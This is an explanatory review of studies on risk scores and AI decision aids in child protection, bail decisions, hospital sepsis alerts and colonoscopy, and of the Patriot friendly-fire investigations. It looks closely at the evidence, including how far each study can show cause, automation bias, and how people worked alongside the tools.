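The evidence for a benefit is encouraging but weak. All six outcomes improved, though none of the improvements was statistically significant on its own at the usual 0.05 level. An index combining the outcomes also improved, falling by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six outcomes in advance, but not the method of combining them. Other methods also showed a fall, with p-values as high as 0.10.

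The share of children in the worst 1% of the index fell by 60%. This is the most striking result, but the researchers hadn't planned the comparison, and the worst 1% contains only about 47 children.

An accidental comparison supports the idea that the score itself mattered. For 11% of the children in the group with the score, the system was temporarily unavailable when the team tried to look up the score. Those children fared about as well as the group without it.

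### Why high-scoring children got no more visits

Teams that could see the score did not investigate more families, either overall or among those with high scores. With or without the score, teams investigated about the same share of families at every score level. This seems odd, given that the score does predict harm.

Part of the explanation is that the children at highest risk are not necessarily those who would benefit most from a visit. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year, and many had an open case, so another visit might add little. A child with a middling score whose mother has just moved in with a violent partner might benefit much more.

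Teams can also choose better among children with similar scores. Suppose a team has 100 high-scoring reports and 100 low-scoring ones, and can investigate 30 of each. Suppose also that 30 of the 200 children are in danger because something at home has recently changed.

| Invented example | Children in danger | Investigations | In danger and visited, without the score | In danger and visited, with the score |
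|---|---|---|---|---|
| High scores | 20 | 30 | 8 | 13 |
| Low scores | 10 | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 60 | 12 | 19 |

The team investigates 30% of each group with or without the score, but reaches seven more of the children in danger with it. If the score did not help identify which high-scoring families had a new problem, sending all 60 investigators to those families would reach only about 12 of the children in danger.

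Grimon and Mills think something like this happened. They suggest that the score spared teams some of the work of piecing together a family's past, so the teams could concentrate on what was new. An earlier draft of their paper, which analysed 3,431 of the children, reports that teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody in their notes, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new" or "prior". However, the researchers chose these words to fit their theory after two open-ended searches of the notes had found no pattern.

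The results of the investigations are better evidence. According to the same draft, investigators found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited when the team had seen the score, compared with 6% when it hadn't. The investigators did not see the score, so the difference most likely arose because the teams sent them to different children.

The trial doesn't establish complementarity because it had no group of families for whom investigations were decided by the score alone, which state law prohibited. Grimon and Mills instead simulated a rule that investigates the 30% of children with the highest scores. In the earlier draft, the real teams did slightly better than the simulated rule, but the difference could be due to chance. The simulation favoured the rule because it was based on the assumption that no child suffers when the rule cancels an investigation that the team would have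 ordered.

### Other agencies used the score differently

In Northampton County, decisions followed the score more closely. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who decide which cases need closer scrutiny received the score alongside the usual records. The agency then placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, while little changed for children at lower risk. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

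Repeat reports are harder to interpret than hospital visits because they depend on who sees the child and decides to call. Foster care also separates a child from the parents whom people had been reporting, so reports could fall whether or not the placement was good for the child. In Colorado, by contrast, repeat reports barely changed while the hospital measures improved. Both trials found that the score helped, but each relies on an outcome that the other doesn't confirm.

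A third trial, in Douglas County, Colorado, shows that a team can see a risk score without changing its decision. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of teams discussing 207 reports, in some cases with the score available. Workers welcomed scores that matched their own view and ignored those in the middle of the range, with one calling a 12 "a very neutral number". When a score contradicted their view, they usually explained it away, for instance by saying that it gave too much weight to old problems. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision.

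Those explanations were often reasonable, since the model lacked the new report. But workers questioned the score only when they disagreed with it. A score that matches their view and goes unquestioned can make them more confident in a wrong decision. Eiermann and colleagues also report that the wider trial's effects were modest.

*Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions by child protection teams with and without an algorithm's score in a county in the western United States, where a technical fault hid the score in the afternoon. Across about 130,000 observations, teams that could see the score investigated slightly fewer low-risk cases, but the effect faded over time. The county did not assign cases to mornings at random, and Vaithianathan's research centre develops tools of this kind.

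### Did the scores widen racial gaps?

Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. In Colorado, the racial gap in investigations appeared to close among children with below-median scores. In this group, teams without the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, while teams with the score investigated both at similar rates. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some of the groups compared may have had as few as 23.

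Gaps in the hospital index by race, ethnicity, sex and income also shrank by half or more in Colorado, but none of these changes was statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported strong evidence for the four changes taken together, which Grimon and Mills now attribute to an error in how their statistical software handled the test.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, is a better place to study race, because more than half of the reports there involve a Black child. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) compares decisions before and after the county introduced a score in 2016. Before then, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to send an investigator for a Black child than for a white child. This gap shrank by 3.3 points afterwards, and the gap in removals within three months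 fell by about half.

This study was not a randomised trial, and two of the three researchers had helped to build the tool. In Allegheny, the tool's highest scores trigger an investigation by default, although a supervisor can override it. The gaps narrowed mainly among these high-risk reports, so the default may have had more effect than the score itself.

### A risk score for a judge

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or to require cash bail. A tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court, commit a crime, or commit a violent crime. A formula then turns these risk scores into a recommendation. Researchers randomly chose the cases in which the judge received the recommendation.

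In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data from the trial. The percentages below come from their counts.

| | Judge without the tool | Judge with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Tool recommends cash bail | 36% | 35% |
| Judge requires cash bail | 25% | 26% |
| Judge's decision matches the recommendation | 70% | 76% |

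The judge agreed with the tool more often after seeing its recommendation, but made about as many wrong decisions as without it. A decision counted as wrong if the judge released someone who then missed court or committed a crime, or required cash bail from someone who would have done neither without it.

Nobody can observe that second kind of error directly, because nobody knows how a person who had to post bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Random assignment solves this problem if the question is only whether the tool changed the number of errors. In an invented example, each group has 1,000 people. Without the tool, the judge gives 750 people a signature bond, of whom 600 return to court and 150 don't. With the tool, 620 return and 130 don't.

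Let N be the number of people in each group who would come back if the judge gave everyone a signature bond. Random assignment makes N about equal in the two groups. The judge wrongly requires cash from N − 600 people without the tool and from N − 620 with it. Total errors are then:

- Without the tool: 150 + (N − 600) = N − 450
- With the tool: 130 + (N − 620) = N − 490

The tool prevents 40 errors, whatever N is. In the real trial, the corresponding difference was close to zero.

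Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the tool would have done alone. It made significantly more errors than the judge in predicting missed court dates and violent crime, and tended to require cash from too many people who would have behaved well. The judge was therefore unlikely to make better decisions by agreeing with it more often. A large language model also did worse than the judge.

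The trial involved only one judge, and another might have used the tool better or worse. But the result fits the wider literature. After reviewing research on courts in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) concludes that AI aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### What might explain the different results?

Several features of the work differed between these trials, and no trial varied them separately.

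| Trial | Who decided | What they saw, and when | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado (Grimon and Mills) | Team of about five | Score, before discussion | Fewer signs of harm in hospital records |
| Northampton County | Supervisors | Score with the usual records | More action for the highest-risk children, fewer later reports |
| Douglas County | Team | Score, after a first discussion | Few changed decisions |
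| Dane County | One judge | Scores and a recommendation | More agreement, no fewer errors |

Team discussion may be the explanation, because one member can bring up something the score leaves out. Grimon and Mills found that the score improved equity more in larger teams. But the county didn't assign workers to teams at random, and the Douglas County teams also discussed each case but changed few decisions.

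Timing could explain the contrast between the two Colorado counties. In the trial with better results, teams saw the score before they deliberated, so it could affect which questions they asked. In Douglas County, teams saw the score after they had reached a view, which they then had to defend or abandon. This resembles the experiments in which clinicians gave a first diagnosis and then mostly kept it. Training also differed. Some Douglas County workers admitted they hadn't read the training materials, while Grimon and Mills describe training with examples of when to disregard the score.

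Discretion is a poor explanation for the trials' different results because the decision-makers in all four could reject the advice. Access to information that the tool lacks doesn't explain the differences well either. The Colorado teams had the new report, but so did the teams in Douglas County, and the Dane County judge must have had some useful information or judgment that the tool lacked in order to outperform it.

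Feedback on past decisions might affect how much people can learn from a score. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that Allegheny's screeners never learned what happened to the families they had assessed, and so had little chance to improve. Judges may at least find out which defendants missed court, and if so, they may have had less to learn from a score than the screeners did.

The results may also differ less than they appear to, because the Colorado effect is only just significant and the trials measured different outcomes. An agency could test the timing explanation cheaply by having some teams open the score before discussing a case and others afterwards, then comparing how many injured children each group finds.

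### Do the scores predict the right thing?

The strongest objection to child-welfare scores is that they predict what the agency will do rather than what will happen to the child. Caseworkers and courts decide whether a child enters foster care. If they have removed Black or poor children more readily than other children in equal danger, a model trained on their decisions will give those children higher scores. Leaving out race doesn't solve this, because a family's past contact with the agency may reflect the same bias.

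Rittenhouse and colleagues cite evidence of such bias from a Michigan study, which found that calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about white children with the same potential for future maltreatment.

Alternatives to predicting removal have faults as well. Allegheny's first model predicted both removal and whether someone would report the child again. In *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains that later versions predict only removal, because a high score for being reported again could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

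Grimon and Mills argue that removal is one of the firmer signs of serious concern in an agency's own records. They also checked the Colorado score against hospital records that its developers didn't have. Among children whose teams couldn't see the score, those with higher scores later suffered more harm, and the pattern was similar across racial, sex and income groups. These results are good evidence against the claim that the score only predicts the agency's behaviour.

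It answers the charge of bias less well, because a score can rise with harm in every group and still be too high for one of them. Hospital records also miss much of what these agencies deal with, since three-quarters of the Colorado reports included an allegation of neglect, which often doesn't lead to a hospital visit.

How much a bias in the target matters depends on how the score is used. A team that treats the score as a summary of the family's history can set it aside when it conflicts with the new report. In Allegheny, a high score starts an investigation unless someone intervenes, so any bias affects families more directly. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that both kinds of wrong decision became rarer there for Black and white children alike, but they identify wrong decisions by whether a removal followed, which is the disputed measure. Comparing the later hospital records of Black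 and white children with the same score would be a more independent check.

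## Studies of tools in daily hospital use

A trial can show that a tool changed decisions without showing how staff used it in their daily work. Researchers who interview staff and watch them at work can find out why a nurse waits before passing on an alert, or what happens when she phones a doctor who is busy resuscitating someone. Hospitals also compare their results before and after they install a tool, which is cheaper than a trial and can cover every patient.

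These methods rarely establish cause. People can describe what they noticed, but they can't reliably say what they would have done without the tool. A before-and-after comparison also reflects everything else that changed, including which patients are diagnosed. Suppose a hospital treats 100 patients for sepsis and 10 die. After it installs an alert, doctors also diagnose 20 milder cases, and one of those patients dies. Even if the alert saved nobody, the death rate falls from 10% to 9.2% (11 of 120).

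### How Duke designed Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina had tried a sepsis alert that failed. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) reports that it popped up more than 100 times a day for some patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. In 2016 a group of the hospital's doctors proposed another attempt, which led to Sepsis Watch, a tool that went live in the emergency department in November 2018.

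The doctors thought most failures came from not following up on sepsis, rather than from not recognising it. The federal treatment standard requires dozens of steps within six hours. Most of the software therefore tracks whether patients have received each part of their treatment. A team that designed the software around the model might have built only an alert.

The model, a neural network, updates each patient's risk every hour, and a separate set of rules checks every five minutes whether a patient already meets the criteria for sepsis. A rapid-response nurse, who also helps with emergencies elsewhere in the hospital, follows the results on a tablet. If a patient meets the criteria or has a risk score above 60%, the nurse reads the record and phones the emergency doctor. The doctor decides whether to treat the patient for sepsis, and the nurse checks that any treatment is completed. At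 the 60% threshold, about one in five high-risk warnings is correct.

The team set that threshold with the nurse's workload in mind, agreeing on a maximum of four high-risk alerts an hour for one nurse (Sendak, 2020, *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*). On an average day, about 14 patients met the sepsis criteria and another 7 were at high risk. Setting the threshold this way is a simple case of joint optimisation and addresses the same trade-off as the earlier alert-load calculation.

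Staff kept changing the arrangements after the launch. At first the rapid-response nurse passed requests to a charge nurse, who was supposed to tell the bedside nurse. The team found that phoning the bedside nurse directly worked better, as Cherns's information principle would suggest. Nurses had also started keeping notes on a paper form, so the next version of the software allowed longer comments and showed which treatments doctors had ordered but nobody had yet given.

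This work took about 8,000 hours of staff time, not counting students and trainees. In the month before the launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses and the emergency department. Sendak and several co-authors are named inventors of the model, which Duke has licensed to a company, so they are partly reporting on their own success.

### The unplanned work of persuasion

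The anthropologist Elish (2018) began studying Sepsis Watch while Duke was still developing it. She and the sociologist Elizabeth Anne Watkins later described much of what the nurses did as "repair work". According to a summary by their publisher, Data & Society, a new AI system breaks existing social arrangements, and someone has to repair them before the technology can work as intended.

At Duke, nurses now had to phone doctors they barely knew and raise a diagnosis for patients they had never seen. Royer (2020), in a summary of *Repairing Innovation*, notes that this reversed the usual hierarchy and caused tension. The nurses responded by learning the doctors' schedules and asking how they were before deciding how to raise a case. HealthExec's *Duke U thinks health AI through* adds that the nurses sometimes discussed several patients in one call. This interrupted the doctor less often,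 but the first patient had to wait until the nurse was ready to discuss the others.

Sandhu (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, describes these calls from interviews with eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. One nurse began by mentioning the patient's symptoms and the tests already ordered, to show that she had read the record. Another felt unable to press for antibiotics because the doctors didn't know who she was. In the early weeks, some doctors worried that they could be sued if they rejected a warning and the patient then developed sepsis. One doctor found the calls "completely disruptive to workflow", particularly when they contained nothing new.

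Doctors trusted the model less than the nurses did. One complained that a call came about an hour after every order for blood cultures. This is plausible because the model's inputs include actions, such as giving antibiotics or measuring lactate, that a doctor may take because she already suspects an infection. Some of the model's warnings may therefore repeat the doctor's suspicion, much as the language models in the diagnostic experiments copied the clinician's answer. Such a call can still help if it prompts staff to complete the treatment.

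The calls might also have helped regardless of what the model predicted. Royer says Elish and Watkins raise this possibility. One doctor told Sandhu that imagining the Sepsis Watch staff looking down from upstairs made the doctor more alert to sepsis. Duke could have tested whether the model's predictions mattered by having nurses phone about patients chosen by the model in some weeks and by a simple rule in others.

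The interviews are good evidence that relaying alerts takes skill and effort that a workflow diagram leaves out, but they can't show how much of the tool's effect depended on that work. Sandhu's participants were volunteers, and 4 of the 15 had helped to design the system. Over several months of observation, Sendak and colleagues found that clinicians may have trusted the model too much at first and then adjusted with experience, a change that short experiments miss.

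### Did patients at Duke do better?

Duke has reported improved treatment of sepsis, but the published figures don't include deaths. Health Data Management's *Duke leverages AI to identify patients with early stage sepsis* gives preliminary results from the pilot. The share of sepsis patients who received the full set of recommended treatments averaged 28% from 2016 to the third quarter of 2018, and 63% over the next two quarters. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation also says compliance with the three-hour part of the treatment standard doubled.

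An average over nearly three years may be a misleading baseline. If compliance had risen steadily from 18% to 38% over that period, the average would be 28%, but the fair baseline would be 38%. The nurses also checked each treatment and phoned when one was missing, so compliance could have improved even if the model detected no patients earlier.

The team considered a randomised trial but chose a before-and-after design. Sendak explains that Duke was working at one site, where a small group of intensively trained nurses might have applied what they had learned to patients in the control group. A registry copy on MedPath lists the study as completed, with 32,003 patients and no control group. Before the launch, 8.9% of patients who developed sepsis in the emergency department died in hospital, which gives Duke a baseline for later death rates.

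Other hospitals can't assume they would get the same result, even if the model is accurate there, because they would also need nurses who know when to phone. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested the model at Summa Health's emergency departments, and *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review, describes its performance across health systems as strong.

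Mortality figures are available for COMPOSER, a similar system in San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model* compares outcomes in two emergency departments before and after nurses began to receive its alerts. Compliance with the treatment standard rose by 5.0 percentage points, and in-hospital sepsis mortality fell by 1.9 points. Nurses reported telling a doctor about the warning in about 55% of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. This is consistent with the alerts having helped, but nurses may also have been more likely to call a doctor about patients who were obviously ill.

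### TREWS sends the alert to the bedside

Johns Hopkins chose a different workflow for its Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). The alert goes directly to the doctor or advanced practice clinician treating the patient, who can open it, see the tool's analysis and record whether the patient has sepsis. Henry, Adams and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS*, studied 469,419 encounters at five hospitals over two years. TREWS flagged 82% of the patients with sepsis. Clinicians recorded a judgment on 73% of alerts within three hours and eventually on 89%.

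The table divides the alerts that clinicians evaluated according to whether the researchers later found sepsis in the patient's record. The figures for unconfirmed alerts are approximate because they were calculated from the study's totals and percentages.

| Clinician's response | Sepsis, by later review of records | No sepsis, by later review of records |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed the alert | 5,388 (71%) | 5,256 (25%) |
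| Did not confirm it | About 2,200 (29%) | About 15,400 (75%) |

Clinicians clearly didn't accept the tool's suggestions automatically. But they failed to confirm more than a quarter of the alerts for patients with sepsis, and about half of the alerts they confirmed were for patients without it. Some of those confirmations may have been over-reliance, and others may have been correct if the review criteria missed real cases. The data don't include what clinicians thought before the alert, so they can't be used to calculate the two reliance measures described earlier.

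### What clinicians said about partnership and trust

Henry, Kornfield and colleagues interviewed 20 doctors and nurses at one of the hospitals for *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (2022). All of them preferred TREWS to the previous alert, which had repeatedly prompted one doctor to reorder a test for patients who didn't have sepsis. Several called TREWS a "second pair of eyes". It brought patients to their attention and helped the team keep track of treatment, while the doctor still made the diagnosis. The researchers describe this as a partnership.

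Few of the clinicians could say how the model worked, and some wrongly thought it checked each reading against a fixed limit. They still came to trust it by seeing how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues recommend it, and reading about how its developers had tested it. They could also ask the developers questions and have the sensitivity of the alerts adjusted.

After early feedback from clinicians, the developers delayed each alert until the patient showed a sign of organ dysfunction, which probably helped. Clinicians got somewhat less warning, but they could check the alert against something visible. An earlier alert about a patient who looked well would have been harder to verify, and clinicians who kept dismissing such alerts might have stopped trusting the later ones.

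However, doctors are more likely to discover some mistakes than others. A doctor who dismisses an alert and later learns that the patient had sepsis knows she was wrong. If she confirms a false alert, gives antibiotics and sees the patient recover, she may conclude that the alert was right. Doctors' trust in a tool can therefore grow with use even if the tool is often wrong.

The interviews are also weak evidence about how much the alerts influenced decisions. Doctors said that an alert might make them consider another diagnosis but did not "sway" them, yet people affected by automation bias may not notice it. Some clinicians worried about automation bias in others, and one had seen colleagues let a tool tell them what to do and stop assessing patients themselves. The hospital also used the tool unusually often. One of the researchers, Suchi Saria, works with Bayesian Health, which develops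 TREWS.

### What the TREWS mortality figure compares

Adams and colleagues published a separate study of TREWS in 2022. Patients with sepsis whose alert was confirmed by a clinician within three hours had a death rate in hospital 3.3 percentage points lower than the others, after adjustment for their symptoms and how ill they were (Mayo Clinic Platform, *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now*, 2022). Inside Precision Medicine gives the relative reduction as 18.2%, which implies that about 15% of these patients died, compared with 18% of the others.

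The TREWS analysis included only patients who had an alert. The AMA explains that the comparison group was patients whose alert was dismissed, confirmed late or never addressed. Popular Science wrote that the system "reduced deaths by nearly 20 percent", but the study didn't compare patients with TREWS to patients without it.

Patients whose alerts were promptly confirmed differed from the others in ways that could affect survival. Henry, Adams and colleagues found that clinicians were more likely to dismiss an alert for a patient with sepsis if the patient was severely ill in other ways or lacked the usual symptoms. Dismissals were also more common in the evening and at night, and less common among emergency staff and clinicians who had recently used the tool. Prompt confirmation may therefore reflect a clearer case, a better-staffed shift or a more attentive doctor.

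Such differences could produce the whole effect. Suppose that 1,000 patients with sepsis have attentive medical teams, which promptly confirm 75% of their alerts, and 1,000 have overstretched teams, which promptly confirm 25%. The death rate is 12% with attentive teams and 18% with overstretched ones, and the alert changes neither rate.

| | Patients of attentive teams | Patients of overstretched teams | Deaths | Death rate |
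|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert promptly confirmed | 750 | 250 | 135 | 13.5% |
| Alert not promptly confirmed | 250 | 750 | 165 | 16.5% |

Patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly had a death rate 3 percentage points lower, but more attentive teams could account for this even if the alert did nothing. Adams and colleagues adjusted only for differences between patients that appear in the records, which don't show how attentive a team was. Prompt confirmation was also associated with an antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner. This finding has the same problem, because a doctor who already suspects sepsis will tend to confirm the alert and order the drugs at about the same time.

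TREWS may still save lives. Randomly assigning departments or hospitals to have an alert would show more clearly whether it does. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a 2025 review, describes a trial of this type in Thailand that tested a different tool. With the alert, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% under standard care. This is much better evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but it doesn't show whether fewer patients die.

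### Epic's sepsis model in 2021 and since

The best-known warning about hospital AI is a 2021 University of Michigan study of the first Epic Sepsis Model. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63 across 38,455 hospitalisations. At the alert threshold they tested, the model flagged 18% of hospitalisations but missed two-thirds of the 2,552 with sepsis. Of the flagged hospitalisations, 12% involved sepsis.

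How often the model caught something the doctors had missed matters more for decision support. It flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or roughly one for every 38 of the about 7,000 hospitalisations it flagged. The other sepsis patients it flagged were already getting timely treatment.

These results are for the old model, and Wong and colleagues found that the second version did better at every site. A hospital choosing a tool today therefore shouldn't use the 2021 figures to estimate how many cases the tool will miss. Neither set of results shows what happened to patients.

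### Kaiser's remote nurses and staged rollout

Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, uses a model called the Advance Alert Monitor to predict which ward patients will deteriorate, from any cause, within about 12 hours. Nurses working remotely review the records of flagged patients. If they agree with the alert, they contact a rapid-response nurse at the patient's hospital, who can go to the bedside before trying to convince the doctor of the risk. Duke's nurses couldn't do this because they worked in another part of the hospital.

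Kaiser introduced the system at 19 of its hospitals in northern California between 2016 and 2019, so *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) could compare hospitals that already had it with those still waiting. In the waiting hospitals, the study identified patients who would have triggered an alert if the system had been running. The analysis covered 15,487 hospitalisations with the system and 28,462 without it.

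The risk of dying within 30 days of reaching the alert threshold was 16% lower with the system, after adjustment for age, illness and other differences (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). If 20 in every 100 such patients would have died without the system, about 17 would die with it.

This is stronger evidence than the TREWS association because Escobar and colleagues counted every patient who reached the threshold, whether or not anyone acted on the alert, so a patient's group didn't depend on how attentive the staff were. However, Kaiser didn't randomize the order in which hospitals started using the system. Patients with the system also tended to be treated later in the study, so general improvements in care could explain part of the difference.

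The result applies to the whole arrangement of model, remote nurses and agreed procedures at each hospital, so it doesn't show that the nurses were essential. Henry, Adams and colleagues argue for sending reliable alerts directly to the bedside, because dedicated staff are expensive and a hospital may want to monitor many conditions. Kaiser's system partly avoids that problem by looking for deterioration of any kind. None of these studies used the same model to compare sending alerts directly to the bedside with having nurses screen them first. That comparison would be the most useful next test for a hospital deciding whether to hire screening nurses.

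### Do doctors lose skill when they use AI?

A tool can improve doctors' decisions while they use it but leave them less able to work without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four centres in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, but doctors still did some examinations without it.

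The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. The third row of the table shows examinations in which doctors used the software.

| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, done without it | 648 | 22.4% |
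| After AI arrived, done with it | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience can't explain the fall. They may have grown used to waiting for the software's marks and searched the screen less actively. Such a loss of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of knowledge.

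The third row shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas less often than they had without it a few months earlier, so something else may also have changed. If the software helps, as randomised trials generally find, the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been working under worse conditions. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so doctors may have been more rushed. Loss of skill could have lowered both later rates, but the study can't separate these explanations because it had no group of doctors who never used AI.

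*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), a later randomised experiment outside medicine, examined learning a skill rather than losing one. In it, 52 programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. AI could have a similar effect on a trainee doctor who has never examined a bowel without it, but a single short programming task is weak evidence about years of clinical training.

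Penda's study suggests that a tool can instead improve skill, since clinicians using its note-checker triggered fewer red alerts at the first check as the study went on. They had to write their own plan before the tool gave feedback, so they kept practising. The colonoscopy software marks a growth while the doctor is still looking for it, which is closer to the automation that Bainbridge warned about. The timing of the advice may therefore affect skill as well as reliance.

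A screening centre could test this by randomly assigning doctors to use the software for all, half or none of their examinations, then measuring what they find without it after six months. If those who had used it half the time kept their skill, regular unassisted sessions would be an easy safeguard.

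## Investigations of failures

When a decision made with a tool ends in deaths or a scandal, a government may open an inquiry. Investigators can obtain records and question witnesses that few researchers could reach. They can often establish the order of events, who was responsible for what, and what each person could see before deciding.

An inquiry can't show how often the same design works, because it starts from a failure. Suppose investigators study ten accidents involving decision-support tools and find a cluttered screen in eight. If 80% of all such tools have cluttered screens, the finding is no evidence that clutter causes accidents. Investigators also can't observe what would have happened with a different design.

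Investigations are also prone to hindsight bias. People who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how foreseeable it was, and a critic can usually find some principle that the design breached. Evidence recorded before the accident partly guards against this, provided it concerns the same fault.

### How a Patriot crew shot down a Tornado

Patriot is a US Army system that detects aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and launches missiles at threats. A person must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode Patriot fires unless a person stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

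The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry. The Patriot crew's screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, and received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

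The software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile because of its flight path and its failure to reply. The criteria covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The battery's crew had little else to check the classification against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through another battery nearby.

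The inquiry listed several contributory factors, but it was more confident about the effect of some than of others.

| Factor | What the inquiry concluded about its effect |
|---|---|
| The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed | A reply would have prevented the shooting |
| The crew fired early, as they had been trained to | The software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited |
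| The crew lacked a wider picture of the airspace | With one, they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft |
| The battery had no codes for a second, unencrypted type of IFF | This made the accident more likely |
| Planners had not allowed for Patriot positions when setting return routes | The Tornado might otherwise have taken a different route |

The inquiry's evidence about what information the crew had and what they were missing supports the view that they lacked observability. The Tornado's crew had the same problem. The most likely fault in their IFF was a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.

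But a working IFF would have prevented the shooting even with the same Patriot screen, crew and training, so the accident isn't evidence that poor observability mattered more than the other factors. Investigators with the same facts can also stress different causes. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), US Central Command blamed the failed IFF and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed existing procedures. The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules of engagement, but counted those rules among the causes.

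The time available is also uncertain. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, not one minute. (MANPRINT is the Army's programme for taking soldiers' abilities into account when it designs equipment.) The two figures may measure different intervals. The difference still matters for any remedy, because a minute might be enough to radio a neighbouring battery, but ten seconds would hardly be enough to question the symbol on the screen.

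### The order that launched a second missile

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, led a study of the shootings for the Army. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that commanders wanted a second look before each launch after the Tornado was lost. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone switched a launcher to ready.

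About a week later, radar interference produced a false ballistic-missile track. The officer directing the battalion's batteries gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only that they should prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor hit the aircraft and killed the pilot.

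This is the clearest breach of predictability in the Patriot cases, because the new safeguard turned the officer's instruction to prepare into an instruction to fire. However, Hawley says the officer either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. Training might solve the first problem, while a prominent display of the mode might do more to prevent forgetting.

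An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't stopped the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias, because the board knew the track was false when it judged that there had been enough evidence to stop the missile. The crew thought they had fired at a real threat and had acted as the Army had trained them.

### What investigators recommended

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three main shortfalls. The encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly. Air-defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq, where it engaged nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights.

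That imbalance can make even very accurate software dangerous. If the software mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 for a missile, it would produce about two false targets over the war alongside nine real ones, so roughly 18% of its targets would be friendly. Two of the 11 US Patriot engagements, also 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The software may have misclassified more aircraft than that, because crews didn't necessarily fire on all of them. A crew told only that the software was right for 19,999 flights in 20,000 would have little reason to hesitate before firing.

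Two shootings are also too few to give a reliable rate. If every flight carried the same independent risk, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one shooting in about 6,000 flights to one in about 170,000. The board warned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes.

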